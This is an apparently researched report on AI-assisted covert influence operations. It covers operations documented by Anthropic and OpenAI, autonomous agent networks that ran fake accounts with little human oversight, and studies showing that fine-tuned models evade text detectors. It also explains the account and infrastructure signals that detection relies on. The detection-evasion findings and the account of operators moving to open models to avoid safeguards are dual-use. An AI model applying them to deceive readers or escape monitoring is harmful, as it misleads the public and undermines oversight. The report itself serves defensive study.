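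The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, or roughly 127 per site, and most drew little visible engagement. For a time, its page about the Democratic Republic of Congo was the most popular part of the network, but some of this popularity may have been artificial because fake personas with ties to that country followed the network's accounts. Anthropic suspects that one or more customers had an interest in the conflict but could not confirm who they were.

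### Profiling voters by constituency

Another operation in Anthropic's report relied on much more detailed data. Anthropic linked it to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology company that sold access to a platform for manipulating elections. The operators used census figures, electoral data and millions of voter records to profile all 222 parliamentary constituencies in Malaysia, focusing on tensions over race, religion and royalty. They also ran about a thousand fake accounts on X and a fake news site, Malaysia Pulse, which republished articles from Russian and Chinese state-aligned outlets as if they were independent Malaysian reporting.

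Data like these can show where a subject is sensitive, but not which message would change opinions there. The operators would have had to test messages on real voters and measure the results to learn that. The platform's dashboards instead counted likes and views that its own fake accounts had produced. One request was for a million artificial views for a single politician's account. An operator who chooses messages by such figures mostly learns how well the fake accounts are working. Anthropic found no evidence that the content spread into real communities.

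Leaked documents suggest that a Chinese company, GoLaxy, may have gone further. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reports that GoLaxy appears to be directing AI-assisted influence campaigns at people in Hong Kong and Taiwan. According to a Lawfare podcast, the documents describe a "Smart Propaganda System" that collects millions of data points a day, builds psychological profiles and generates personas. If the system works as described, it could tailor messages to individuals on a large scale. But companies can exaggerate what their products do, and Cambridge Analytica also promoted psychological profiling without showing that it changed votes.

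*Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026) reported that American officials also feared foreign operators would use AI to plan large campaigns aimed at the November 2026 midterm elections, although it was unclear whether anyone was doing so.

### Impersonating an activist

The most closely tailored operation that Anthropic found targeted people who already trusted a particular activist. Anthropic linked it to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition movement, and its political wing. The operators had Claude read about 8,400 of the activist's Telegram posts and copy his writing style. They then used a clone of his account to hold live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know an AI was involved.

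The operators also built profiles of people inside Iran and grouped them by city, age, occupation, politics and arrest history. They used about 52,000 archived messages to produce psychological profiles of dozens of people.

This operation used more kinds of context than the news sites did. The model had information about the reader, could follow the conversation, and wrote in the voice of somebody the reader knew. Earlier research found that people give more weight to a source who resembles them, and they should give even more to a friend. But we can't tell how much more from this operation, because nobody knows whether the contacts changed their minds. The operation also seems to have directly deceived few people. In one instance, the impersonation accounts sent an invented news headline to more than 30 contacts at once.

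Even a small operation of this kind could do serious harm. Someone in Iran who confides in a friend about politics takes a risk because they trust that friend, and the profiles included people who had already been arrested.

### Sounding like ordinary people

Other operators used astroturfing, which means faking independent grassroots support. In Kenya, one operator gave Claude topics, arguments and hashtags, and asked for batches of 50 tweets that would read like spontaneous comments. Some praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices, while others claimed that the opposition coalition was falling apart. The operator had already chosen the political message, and Anthropic concluded that the model mainly added volume and made the tweets look authentic. The tweets do not seem to have reached any real people.

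An operator in Bangladesh used Claude to adapt invented news to people who read little. The stories, in Bengali, favoured the Awami League, a party that lost power in 2024, and attacked its opponents. They were for livestreams aimed at the party's rural supporters, and used simple language "so even village people understand". Claude produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories. Anthropic found matching videos on several channels but no evidence that they reached a wider audience.

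OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes operators, probably in China, who changed their claimed identity to suit the audience. When writing in English, they posed as Americans from various backgrounds, complained that data centres were raising household electricity bills, and linked to genuine news stories. When writing to overseas Chinese audiences, they posed as immigrants, students, mothers and investors living in the United States. Some of these messages urged a former Chinese police officer who already had an audience to speak publicly about American policy failures.

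Another group of accounts that OpenAI banned criticised American tariffs and asked for cartoons that showed Donald Trump but never Xi Jinping. It also requested posts in Italian, Japanese and the traditional Chinese characters used in Taiwan. Neither campaign appears to have attracted much real engagement. Even if opposition to data centres had grown, the growth could not be credited to the data-centre posts, because many Americans were already opposed.

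Advertisers can use the same methods. The Kenyan operator had a marketing persona and used an identical process to turn promotions for shops and brands into tweets that looked unpaid. Reddit forums for product recommendations would suit covert marketing, since readers go there for the experience of other customers. An AI account could pose as a customer who had owned a bicycle for six years, much as the Zurich accounts invented professions and relatives.

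### Borrowing an outlet's credibility

The operations that reached more people usually reached them through an organisation that already had an audience. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes one such operation from Iran and another from Russia.

The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to improve long articles about the US-Iran conflict and to write pitches to editors. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that nearly 100 articles appeared in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. One outlet had almost 2 million Facebook followers.

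Better writing probably helped in this case. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) that AI helped the operators write convincingly enough for legitimate outlets to publish them. He thought a similar Iranian operation would have struggled much more a few years ago. The operators got editors to accept their articles and hid their identities for more than a year, but there is no evidence about how readers responded to the articles.

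The same operators also used ChatGPT to write batches of social media comments, which attracted few views or replies. The comparison is useful because one group tried both approaches with the same tools, although articles and comments differ in many ways. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) adds that OpenAI has also seen this pattern more broadly: among the 30 covert operations it has exposed in two and a half years, those that placed material in real media outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts.

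The Russian operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. In these reports, they said they had posed as an education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Bandera was a Ukrainian nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. After a Polish outlet covered one of the events, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring Bandera's supporters from entering the country. According to NPR, OpenAI considers this the widest-reaching influence operation it has found.

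The story spread because it touched an old grievance between Poles and Ukrainians, which the operators did not need a language model to know about. They also took credit for events they had not caused, so their claims of success need checking. Their supposed research centre in Latin America depended on people too. It recruited local researchers who, as far as OpenAI could tell, did not know they were working for Russians, and much of what the centre published was these researchers' original work. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes another set of Russian accounts that promoted a self-described "expert community" based in Israel.

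Anthropic likewise found that campaigns reached their widest real audiences through state media. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to prepare pro-Russian material for a radio station in the capital, Bangui, and made it look like the work of local journalists. People working for Russian state outlets used Claude to write for audiences in Moldova, Latin America and Africa. The output that Anthropic could match to published material ranged from a Telegram post with about 2,000 views to text that was broadcast.

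These cases suggest that most operations were not limited mainly by a shortage of writers. The French agency had almost unlimited text but hardly any readers, while the Iranian operators reached more people with about a hundred articles. AI may still help an operation gain credibility, as it seems to have done with the editors, but the audience came from the outlets.

### How does the Breakout Scale measure reach?

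Anthropic and OpenAI both rate influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which comes from the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. The scale runs from 1 to 6 and describes how far material has spread from where it started. The table shows roughly what the lower five categories mean, judging by how the companies have used them.

| Category | How far the material spread | Operations with this rating |
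|---|---|---|
| 1 | It stayed on one platform | Kenyan tweets; posts about American tariffs |
| 2 | It appeared on several platforms, but few real people passed it on | French news sites; Malaysian platform; impersonated activist; Iranian comments |
| 3 | It ran on several platforms, sometimes through channels outside the operation | Invented news in Bangladesh; campaigns by Iranian state bodies |
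| 4 | News outlets or broadcasters carried it | Radio in the Central African Republic; articles by invented journalists |
| 5 | A public figure responded to it | Russian operation in Latin America |

Anthropic rated eight of its nine cases, placing one in Category 1, three in Category 2, three in Category 3 and one in Category 4. The other Category 3 case, which Anthropic linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates, was an operation against the Muslim Brotherhood. Its operator wrote testimony for two people to give at the UN Human Rights Council as if they were independent witnesses, but Anthropic could not confirm that the council heard it.

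Operators can mislead the people who rate their campaigns. OpenAI originally put an operation called Stop News in Category 3, largely because it seemed to have partnerships with British websites. Researchers, including the French government agency VIGINUM, later showed that these partnerships were probably fictional.

Persuasion that works within one community also rates low on the scale. The Zurich accounts earned dozens of deltas on r/ChangeMyView, but while the experiment was secret, their comments would have belonged in or near Category 1, because almost all of them stayed in one forum. The impersonated activist could have changed the mind of every contact he had without moving up the scale. A low rating is good evidence that an operation did not spread widely, but weak evidence of how it affected the people it reached. This limitation matters more when an operation's messages closely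 fit a small group.

### Have AI swarms arrived?

Some recent campaigns have relied much less on human operators. *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, New York Times, September 2026) reports that Iran, China and groups in Israel used hundreds of AI agents built on freely available Chinese models. The agents opened networks of fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with false posts about politics and current events. The reporters describe the campaigns as crude, but unnamed American officials said they were among the first in which agents with Chinese models handled every stage.

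In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) nevertheless find no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale. The two claims can both be right, because a few hundred agents that open accounts and coordinate their posts have some features of a swarm but may not learn from the communities they enter. The researchers expect operations that combine people and AI to appear before fully autonomous ones. People supply local knowledge, contacts and judgement, while models supply volume, translation and help maintaining personas.

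Most of the exposed operations fit that description. Each feature of a swarm has a partial counterpart in at least one of them.

| Feature of a swarm | Closest documented example |
|---|---|
| Lasting identity and memory | The Iranian opposition's shared AI agent, which kept instructions and approved sources from one session to the next |
| A shared goal with varied content | The French agency's rewritten news stories |
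| Adjusting to people's responses | Live conversations with the activist's contacts |
| Little human oversight | The agents that opened and ran their own accounts |
| Several platforms | The same agents, on four social networks |

The Iranian opposition's system combined more of these features than most, but a committee of people still approved its material. Automatic learning from each community's reactions is the hardest feature to find in practice. OpenAI notes that the data-centre campaign operators' work report described repeatedly testing topics, formats and audiences on Facebook. This does not show that the tests made their posts more persuasive.

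There is some evidence that fake accounts are becoming more lifelike. Two Six Technologies' *More sophistication, less slop* analysed pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X from 2024 to 2026. It found that they increasingly behaved like people and used AI to add images and translate posts, instead of flooding the platform with text. The company identified the accounts with its own machine-learning models, so the result depends on how well those models distinguish covert accounts from real supporters.

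Simulations can show how a swarm might be organised, but they are weaker evidence about persuasion. *IO Factory* (Schroeder, 2026) simulated campaigns with up to 100,000 agents and recorded who saw which messages and how the agents' beliefs changed. The researcher configures those beliefs, so changes in them cannot show how much real people would change their minds.

### Are the exposed campaigns typical?

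The low ratings cover only the operations that investigators detected, and more successful ones may have stayed hidden. Anthropic says it stopped several operations before they could build an audience, so their low reach partly reflects the ban. Developers also have no accounts to ban when operators run an open model on their own computers.

Detection can also bias the record in the other direction. Suppose 10 out of 100 operations reach a wide audience. The table shows what investigators would find under two assumptions.

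| | Wide-reaching operations detected | Other operations detected | Apparent success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful operations hide better | 2 of 10 | 54 of 90 | 4% |
| Successful operations attract attention | 8 of 10 | 36 of 90 | 18% |

The true rate is 10% in both rows. Hiding well plausibly explains some kinds of success, since forum members have no reason to investigate a persona that fits in perfectly. But an operation that gets into newspapers also attracts fact-checkers. Antoniuk reports that some false claims from the Russian operation in Latin America spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials. The operations missing from the record are therefore more likely to be small and well adapted than enormous, although a large one could still escape notice if nobody connected its accounts.

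One way to reduce the problem is to follow a false story instead of a set of accounts. Jackson and Hendrix (2026), in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, present an interview with Linvill and his colleague Patrick Warren about 11 stories that a Russian campaign called Storm-1516 invented about the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy. The stories accused him or his wife of extravagant purchases, such as jewellery from Cartier. Hardly anybody had previously mentioned these goods in connection with Zelenskyy, so the researchers could estimate each story's share of the conversation on X:

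*share = posts containing "Zelenskyy" and the story's keyword ÷ all posts containing "Zelenskyy"*

In the week after a story appeared, its share averaged about 8%. That is a lot of attention for an invented story, and far more than most of the fake accounts in the companies' reports attracted. The campaign used influencers to plant its stories in communities that wanted to believe them, so it adapted largely by choosing its audience. Linvill argues that changing what people talk about can be enough, because politicians may take the conversation as a sign of what the public believes.

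The share does not show how many people believed a story, because posts that mocked or corrected it would usually contain its keyword too. It also does not show how much AI contributed. The researchers chose stories that were already well documented, and these were probably more successful than average.

DiResta (2026) assesses in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that generative AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that it remains uncertain whether the campaigns influence public opinion. Reports of AI propaganda often conflate these two questions. Documented cases show that a single operator can now do work that once needed a newsroom, and that editors have accepted articles by authors who do not exist. There is still no evidence of changed opinions, and the companies' reports are unlikely to provide it because the companies cannot see most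 material once it leaves their systems.

Counting a campaign's human readers may also miss influence that passes through AI tools and search engines. In October 2026, a fake video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated the video's falsehoods, which could give them more credibility than a social media post would. Schroeder and colleagues describe Pravda, a pro-Kremlin network of websites that has few human visitors and seems to exist mainly to get its articles into the training data of language models. The French agency also designed its articles to raise its sites' standing with search engines, so some of their influence could have come through search results, which counts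 of likes and shares don't include.

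## Why does adaptation make AI persuasion harder to detect?

Detecting covert AI persuasion means finding patterns more regular than ordinary human activity, in the text, in one account's behaviour or in similarities between accounts. Adaptation weakens all three kinds of evidence because a message that suits its forum, its thread and its supposed author stands out less. Adaptation does much less to hide a campaign's practical details, such as servers, registration dates and schedules.

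### What do detectors look for?

Text detection relies on statistical traces of how models write. Because models favour likely words, some detectors run a passage through a second model and measure how predictable each word is. Others are classifiers trained on labelled examples of human and AI writing. Unmodified models leave many of these traces. In *When Detection Fails*, GPT-4o's posts for X contained far more emojis than people's posts, as well as more hashtags and contractions. After the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary tweets, most of these differences became negligible, though it then used fewer hashtags than people did.

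Account detection relies on an account's history and posting patterns. The bots in earlier research tended to post very often, use many hashtags and give simple replies, according to the summary in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2026). A language model can hold a conversation and keep one persona's opinions and manner consistent across threads, so the account's history looks like an ordinary member's.

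Network detection relies on finding accounts that are more alike than chance would explain. They may share wording or links, or post at the same time. Copied wording is the easiest of these signs to search for, and tailoring each message removes it. A moderator could quickly find twenty accounts that praised a cycle lane with the same sentence, but the same search would miss twenty accounts that each gave a different reason for supporting it.

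### How far does fine-tuning reduce accuracy?

In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko simulated a reasonably well-equipped operator. They had GPT and Llama models write 505,159 posts on 11 divisive topics, including Brexit, abortion and the war in Ukraine, and compared them with 11,000 tweets that people had written before March 2022. They used some models as released and fine-tuned others on up to 2,000 tweets, for no more than $26 per model. The table shows how often two detectors and a group of 250 people correctly identified posts as human or AI-written. Guessing would be right about half the time.

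| | GPT-4o as released | GPT-4o fine-tuned on tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on the same model's posts | 99.9% | 71.6% |
| GPTZero, a commercial detector | 94.5% | 49.4% |
| Human readers | 61.2% | 53.9% |

The classifier's scores come from ideal conditions, in which the defender has thousands of labelled posts from the operator's own model. A real operator would keep a fine-tuned model private, so the defender would have to train the classifier on posts from other models. A classifier for one small fine-tuned Llama model was right 86.4% of the time when trained on that model's own posts, but 78.2% of the time when trained on posts from a near-identical model, fine-tuned in the same way on more tweets. Classifiers trained only on posts from unmodified models were right between 50% and 56% of the time on fine-tuned ones, so that training was almost no help.

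The posts were short, and the researchers expect detectors to do better on forums such as Reddit, where people write longer posts. But the models date from 2024, and the researchers did not try to avoid detection beyond making the posts sound natural.

*Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Its researchers trained classifiers to tell real replies from models' imitations of particular users. When the models had only a description of the user to work from, the classifiers were right at least 85% of the time. After the researchers improved the imitations in several ways, the classifiers were still right 70–80% of the time. Emotional tone was among the most persistent differences. The models had trouble matching how hostile people were and how they expressed positive and negative feelings.

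Both studies trained classifiers on the output of the model they were testing, and both reached roughly 70% to 80% accuracy on the best imitations. That is enough to show that two large collections of text differ, but far too low to judge a single comment. The emotional differences may also help detection less in some forums than in others. An even-tempered reply stands out in a furious political thread, but less so on r/ChangeMyView, where the rules call for that tone.

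### Do newer detectors do better?

AI writing is much easier to detect in long texts. Desai and colleagues asked models whether a person or an AI had written the prose in a document. On a varied sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o, from 2024, was right 55% of the time, and Claude Fable 5.2 was right 94% of the time. On a larger collection, Gemini 4 Carbon and the commercial detector Pangram 4.1 each caught 97% of fully AI-written texts. Gemini wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts, and Pangram flagged none.

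But these documents averaged 751 words and were mostly things like essays, news articles, stories and reviews. A forum reply may be two sentences long, and its writer may have tailored it to the thread. Accuracy was also lower, at around 80%, when a model had rewritten or polished a person's draft.

In a test closer to adapted persuasion, Trokhymovych and colleagues had two open models impersonate real members of Reddit and Telegram discussions in 17 languages, replying at the same point in a thread as the real person had. They measured the chance that a detector would give an AI message a higher score than a human one, so random guessing would score 0.5. Existing detectors scored between 0.60 and 0.70. A classifier the team trained on its own imitations scored 0.97.

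More context made the imitations harder to detect. When the models were also given the person's replies in similar discussions, the best classifier's score fell from 0.986 to 0.953, and one existing detector's fell from 0.75 to 0.66. The best classifier also did worse on short messages, scoring 0.92 on those under 50 characters and 0.99 on those over 150.

The high scores depended on knowing which models had written the text. Trokhymovych and colleagues also tested their classifiers on Twitter accounts whose own posts had revealed that an AI ran them, and the best score on single messages was only 0.72. Retraining on newer examples helps, but it can happen only after those examples have appeared. *Detecting AI-Generated Content on Social Media with Multi-modal Language Models* (2026) describes a system in large-scale use that continually collects new examples but may still lag behind new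 models.

### Judging an account instead of a comment

A detector can recover much of the lost accuracy by averaging its scores over many messages from one account. If each message is independent evidence and the scores follow bell curves, then

*separation after n messages = separation after one message × √n*

where separation is the gap between the average scores of AI and human accounts, measured against how much the scores vary. Averaging 20 messages makes the separation about 4.5 times as large. That would raise a score of 0.72 to more than 0.99. On the Twitter accounts, one of Trokhymovych and colleagues' classifiers in fact reached about 0.97 with 20 messages.

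The shortfall probably arises because one person's messages are not independent. If someone's ordinary prose resembles a model's, the resemblance will appear in every comment, and averaging across comments will increase the detector's confidence in the wrong result. The researchers say that their detectors should never ban accounts automatically and that a person should review any penalty.

The test was also fairly easy because it used older bots that had already revealed themselves. Averaging needs enough messages from each account, so it can't help with an account that has posted only twice or a campaign that spreads its comments thinly over many accounts.

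### What do moderators notice?

Forum moderators often combine these kinds of evidence by hand. For *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing*, Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman (2023) interviewed 15 moderators of Reddit communities that restricted AI content. Twelve looked for telltale patterns in posts, six considered the poster's account and past behaviour, four noticed departures from the forum's usual style, and four noticed factual errors. An r/AskHistorians moderator said that regulars' answers form a sort of genre, and that AI answers felt too formal for it. On r/ChangeMyView, suspicious posts often read very differently from the same user's other comments.

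Most of these signs come from poor adaptation. A model that has learned from a forum's successful answers may follow their conventions, and an account written by a model from the start won't necessarily change style. Factual errors are a partial exception, but a moderator has to know the subject to find them.

The moderators thought their methods worked but were slow. They had little way of knowing how well they worked, because nobody told them which AI comments they had missed. One r/news moderator said, "We see the obvious stuff and we prune the obvious stuff", and assumed there was much more. The interviews took place in mid-2023, when AI writing was easier to recognise. More recently, users of r/ChangeMyView voiced no suspicion of the Zurich accounts.

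A larger and newer study suggests that people mainly notice writing that doesn't suit its setting. *Contextuality and Contradictions* (Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,882 cases in which Wikipedia editors had labelled a page as AI-generated, and surveyed 74 students in Vermont. The students associated AI with neutral, unemotional writing, while the editors associated it with enthusiasm and promotional language. Each group was suspicious of writing that its own community would consider out of place, which is what community alignment is meant to avoid.

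The study did not check whether the suspicions were correct, and three editors placed about 70% of the Wikipedia labels. The reasons given for the labels also became less informative over time. In December 2025, around 80% of them mentioned a feature of the text. By September 2026, fewer than 20% did, and most cited an outside source instead, such as a noticeboard where the community lists suspect pages.

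### How often is a flag right?

A detector that seems accurate can still be wrong about most of the comments it flags, because human comments greatly outnumber AI ones. If p is the share of comments that AI wrote, c is the share of those that the detector catches, and f is the share of human comments that it wrongly flags, then

*share of flags that are right = p × c ÷ (p × c + (1 − p) × f)*

Suppose a forum receives 10,000 comments, of which AI wrote 200. A detector that catches 90% of the AI comments and wrongly flags 5% of the human ones will produce 180 correct flags and 490 false ones, so only 27% of its flags are right. The table compares this with three other detectors.

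| Detector | AI comments caught | Human comments flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 5% | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| Catches 55%, wrongly flags 5% | 110 | 490 | 18% |
| Is right 71.6% of the time about both kinds | 143 | 2,783 | 5% |
| Catches 97%, wrongly flags 0.01% | 194 | 1 | 99% |

In the second row, the AI comments are better adapted, so the detector catches fewer of them but makes just as many false accusations. A moderator could make it more sensitive to catch the rest, but it would then falsely accuse more people. The third row uses the best accuracy that Dawkins and colleagues achieved on fine-tuned GPT-4o, assuming the detector was equally accurate on both kinds of post. The last row uses results for long documents, and we shouldn't expect the same from short forum comments.

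The assumption that AI wrote 2% of the comments is plausible for a discussion forum. *Machines in the Crowd?* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025) searched 9 million long comments posted in 51 Reddit communities from 2022 to 2024. The share it identified as AI-written peaked at 1.28% in r/politics, in September 2023, but reached 8.46% in r/teenagers. At 8%, 61% of the flags from the detector in the first row would be correct, so the same detector's flags can be useful in one forum and mostly wrong in another.

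These estimates are deliberately cautious. La Cava and colleagues counted only comments their detector rated as almost certainly AI-written. Those tended to have the warm, appreciative tone of an AI assistant, so the count is most likely to miss well-adapted comments. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026), which searched 223,775 comments for AI writing, had a related problem because one of its detectors could reliably recognise only GPT-4o in comments. Nobody therefore knows how much adapted AI text Reddit contains, and without that number nobody can say exactly how often flagged comments are really AI-written.

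### Who gets wrongly accused?

Detectors wrongly flag some people's writing more often than others'. Morgenstern and colleagues cite a test of 14 detectors by Weber-Wulff and colleagues, in which average accuracy was 96% on human writing but only 76% on human writing that software had translated into English. Suppose 1,000 of the 9,800 human comments in the example had been machine-translated, and the detector made errors at those rates. It would wrongly flag 240 of the translated comments and 352 of the others, so about a tenth of the human comments would receive about 40% of the false flags.

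Detectors can also be biased against people who write in English as a second language, even when those people use no software. Desai and colleagues report a very low error rate, but they excluded non-English texts and texts that might have been machine-translated, so their result does not show whether newer detectors have fixed the translation problem.

Some second-language writers use AI to correct their grammar or make an argument clearer. Three of the moderators whom Lloyd and colleagues interviewed saw this as a legitimate benefit. A detector of AI text can correctly flag their comments, but the opinions are still the writers' own. The detector cannot distinguish these writers from paid operators, because the difference is in who is posting and why.

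The evidence of bias against autistic people is weaker. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) ran nearly 60,000 Reddit posts through a detector built to recognise GPT-2. It flagged 1.9% of posts by people who were probably autistic and 1.5% of other posts. The difference is small, the detector is very old, and AI may have written some of the posts.

People make similar mistakes. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes reviewers who called two books AI-generated, although neither could contain text by a language model. The reviewers seem to have meant that the writing was generic or repetitive. Some students in the Vermont survey likewise read the remark "this feels very chatgpt" as a way of dismissing someone's opinion. One moderator of a political forum told Lloyd and colleagues that such accusations are themselves uncivil.

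Detection can also wrongly flag sincere members of a community, because they come to write alike. Suppose someone emails the Station Road cyclists, asking them to comment on the lane before Friday and suggesting three points. A dozen of them might post similar comments the same evening, some from accounts they had opened that day. This resembles the astroturfing that network detection looks for, although every comment comes from a real resident who means it. An operator's accounts could look more independent than the residents if each account gave a different reason.

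Someone who took the trouble to write in a second language may not come back after being falsely accused. For this reason, a moderator of r/explainlikeimfive preferred to watch a suspected user for a while before acting, and one from r/ChangeMyView said the team always tries to talk to the person. Both approaches take time, and a campaign can continue in the meantime.

### What can adapted text not hide?

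Rewriting a message does not change where a website is hosted or when somebody opened an account. Anthropic connected the French agency's fake newsrooms partly through such details. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes evidence that only an AI provider would see. The people behind the data-centre campaign wrote their instructions in Simplified Chinese but asked for posts in both English and Chinese.

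| Signal | Example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Shared infrastructure | About 70 supposedly independent news sites ran on the same hosting set-up | Campaigns that have no websites and only post on other people's |
| Creation dates | The agency registered its domains within ten weeks, and most of its 250 commenting accounts dated from June and July 2025 | Accounts that are years old |
| Synchronised publication | Several sites published near-identical articles within three minutes | Accounts that answer individual threads as they appear |
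| Activity visible to the AI provider | Instructions in one language for posts in another | Models that run on the operator's own computers |

Each signal can also implicate innocent people. Small organisations often share a hosting company, and a dramatic news event can bring many new members to a forum at once. Unconnected sites can also publish at nearly the same time, because many newsrooms run the same news agency's story minutes after it arrives. If five unconnected sites each published one article on a subject at a random minute of the day, the chance that all five would appear within three minutes of each other would be about 5 × (3 ÷ 1,440)⁴, or roughly one in ten billion, but real newsrooms don't publish at random. The timing was therefore convincing mainly because the sites also had invented journalists and shared hosting.

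Combining signals can prevent many of the false flags that come from relying on one. In the earlier example, a detector produced 180 correct flags and 490 false ones. Suppose all the AI comments come from one operator, who opened 60% of the accounts in a single fortnight, and that only 3% of other accounts date from that fortnight. If a moderator acts only on flagged comments from accounts opened in that fortnight, about 108 AI comments and 15 human ones remain, so 88% of the flags are correct instead of 27%. However, the moderator misses 92 of the 200 AI comments. The improvement also depends on the signals being unrelated. If many of the new accounts belonged to recent immigrants whose English the detector misjudged, checking account dates would remove far fewer of the false flags.

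Volunteer moderators can see only some of this evidence, such as an account's age and past comments. Reddit's staff have more sophisticated tools, and a moderator of r/AskHistorians described asking them for help when bots using ChatGPT attacked the forum. Reddit's spam filters also caught most of the Zurich accounts.

AI providers can see a campaign before it starts, because operators use models to plan as well as to write. Anthropic traced three Iranian operations to particular state institutions because the operators repeatedly mentioned their employers and roles to Claude, even though they had disguised their location. It also linked 29 Claude accounts to a single operator in Bangladesh. However, a provider sees only what its customers type, and they may type false information, as the Zurich team did about consent.

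A provider may also see only part of a campaign. When OpenAI banned the accounts promoting a Russian-linked "expert community", it mainly disrupted social media posts, while the core of the operation appeared to be a website. Outsiders sometimes have to supply the missing information. Anthropic, for example, began investigating the Central African radio operation after a tip from the research project All Eyes on Wagner.

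Operators can avoid providers by using open models. Recorded Future (2025) reported that CopyCop, a Russian network that impersonates news outlets, was probably writing its articles with two modified versions of a Llama model on its own servers. According to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026), Anthropic has seen surveillance operators switch to open models when its safeguards caused them too much trouble. Investigators can still examine CopyCop's public articles, its sites and their hosting, but no company has a record of the instructions given to the models.

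The hardest case to detect is probably a single persona that posts a few well-adapted comments a week in one forum. It has no website to trace and no partner accounts to compare it with, and its comments may be too few and too short for a reliable text score. It can reach far fewer people than a network can, but one trusted account could still have a meaningful influence in a forum of a few hundred members, such as the Station Road business group.

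## What can platforms, AI developers and lawmakers do?

Even a covert AI persuader that nobody can detect from its writing needs information about its audience, a language model, an account to post from, and readers who don't know that they are dealing with an AI. Platforms, AI companies and lawmakers can make each of these harder to get, but most measures affect only one.

| What the persuader needs | Main measures | What they tend to miss |
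|---|---|---|
| Information about the audience | Hidden posting histories, limits on political targeting | Public threads, copied posts, whatever people reveal in conversation |
| A model | Usage policies, refusals, account bans | Models on the operator's own computers |
| An account | Human verification, labels for bots, spam removal | Real people who post AI-written text |
| Readers who don't know | AI labels, statements of purpose, general warnings | Operators who ignore the duty to disclose |

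### Hiding people's posting histories

Reddit lets users hide their past posts from other users. This setting would have given the Zurich team's model much less information for guessing people's traits. But moderators complained that bot farms were using it to conceal coordinated accounts, according to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site. Ordinary members report many suspicious accounts, but they cannot see hidden histories. Reddit's automated systems can still examine them, and moderators can see them for a limited time after a user posts in their forum.

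One moderator suggested that accounts should be at least a year old before they can hide anything, to make bot farming more expensive. The extra cost might be small, since Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) found a seller offering accounts registered in 2022 for about 56 cents each.

Hiding users' posting histories probably protects privacy more than it limits persuasion. Personal information seems to add little to a model's persuasiveness, and a persuader can still read the current thread or look for copies of old posts elsewhere.

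### Political advertising in the EU

The European Union restricts the use of personal data in political advertising through Regulation (EU) 2024/900, most of which has applied since 10 October 2025. Political advertisers may target people online only with data obtained directly from them, and only if they explicitly consent to its use for political advertising. They may not profile people using sensitive data such as ethnicity, religion or political opinions. Political advertisements must also be labelled and name their sponsor. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) note in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* that when a sponsor uses personal data for targeting, recipients must be told the main criteria and the logic behind their selection.

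Google and Meta stopped carrying political advertisements in the EU shortly before the regulation took full effect, citing legal uncertainty and the difficulty of complying. This ended paid political microtargeting on their services more completely than the new limits would have. But it also removed ads that carried a label and named their sponsor, and gave campaigns a reason to put more effort into unpaid posts.

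The regulation does little about forum comments, although in principle it can cover more than advertising space. If Station Road were in an EU country, a contractor who secretly paid for posts to influence the council's decision might well be breaking the law. But enforcement is much easier when a platform sells an advertisement, because the platform knows who paid for it, which audience they chose and where to put the label. When an AI account replies to a shopkeeper, the platform sees only a member's comment.

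The Zurich accounts used guesses about people's ethnicity and politics, which advertisers may not use for profiling, but nobody had bought an advertisement. Lawmakers could not sensibly close this gap by treating every political comment as advertising, because most comments are people's own opinions, which the regulation exempts.

### Verifying accounts

In March 2026, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced new rules for automated accounts. Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* reports that permitted bots have carried an "[App]" label on their profiles since 31 March. Reddit does not check every account, but it may ask one that behaves like a bot to confirm that a person is behind it.

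PPC Land describes three ways to do this. A passkey requires a physical action, such as unlocking a phone, but one person could use it for many accounts. World ID, a biometric service, aims to show that someone is a distinct person without revealing their name. Reddit regards government identity documents as the worst option and plans to use them only where the law requires them, as in the United Kingdom and Australia.

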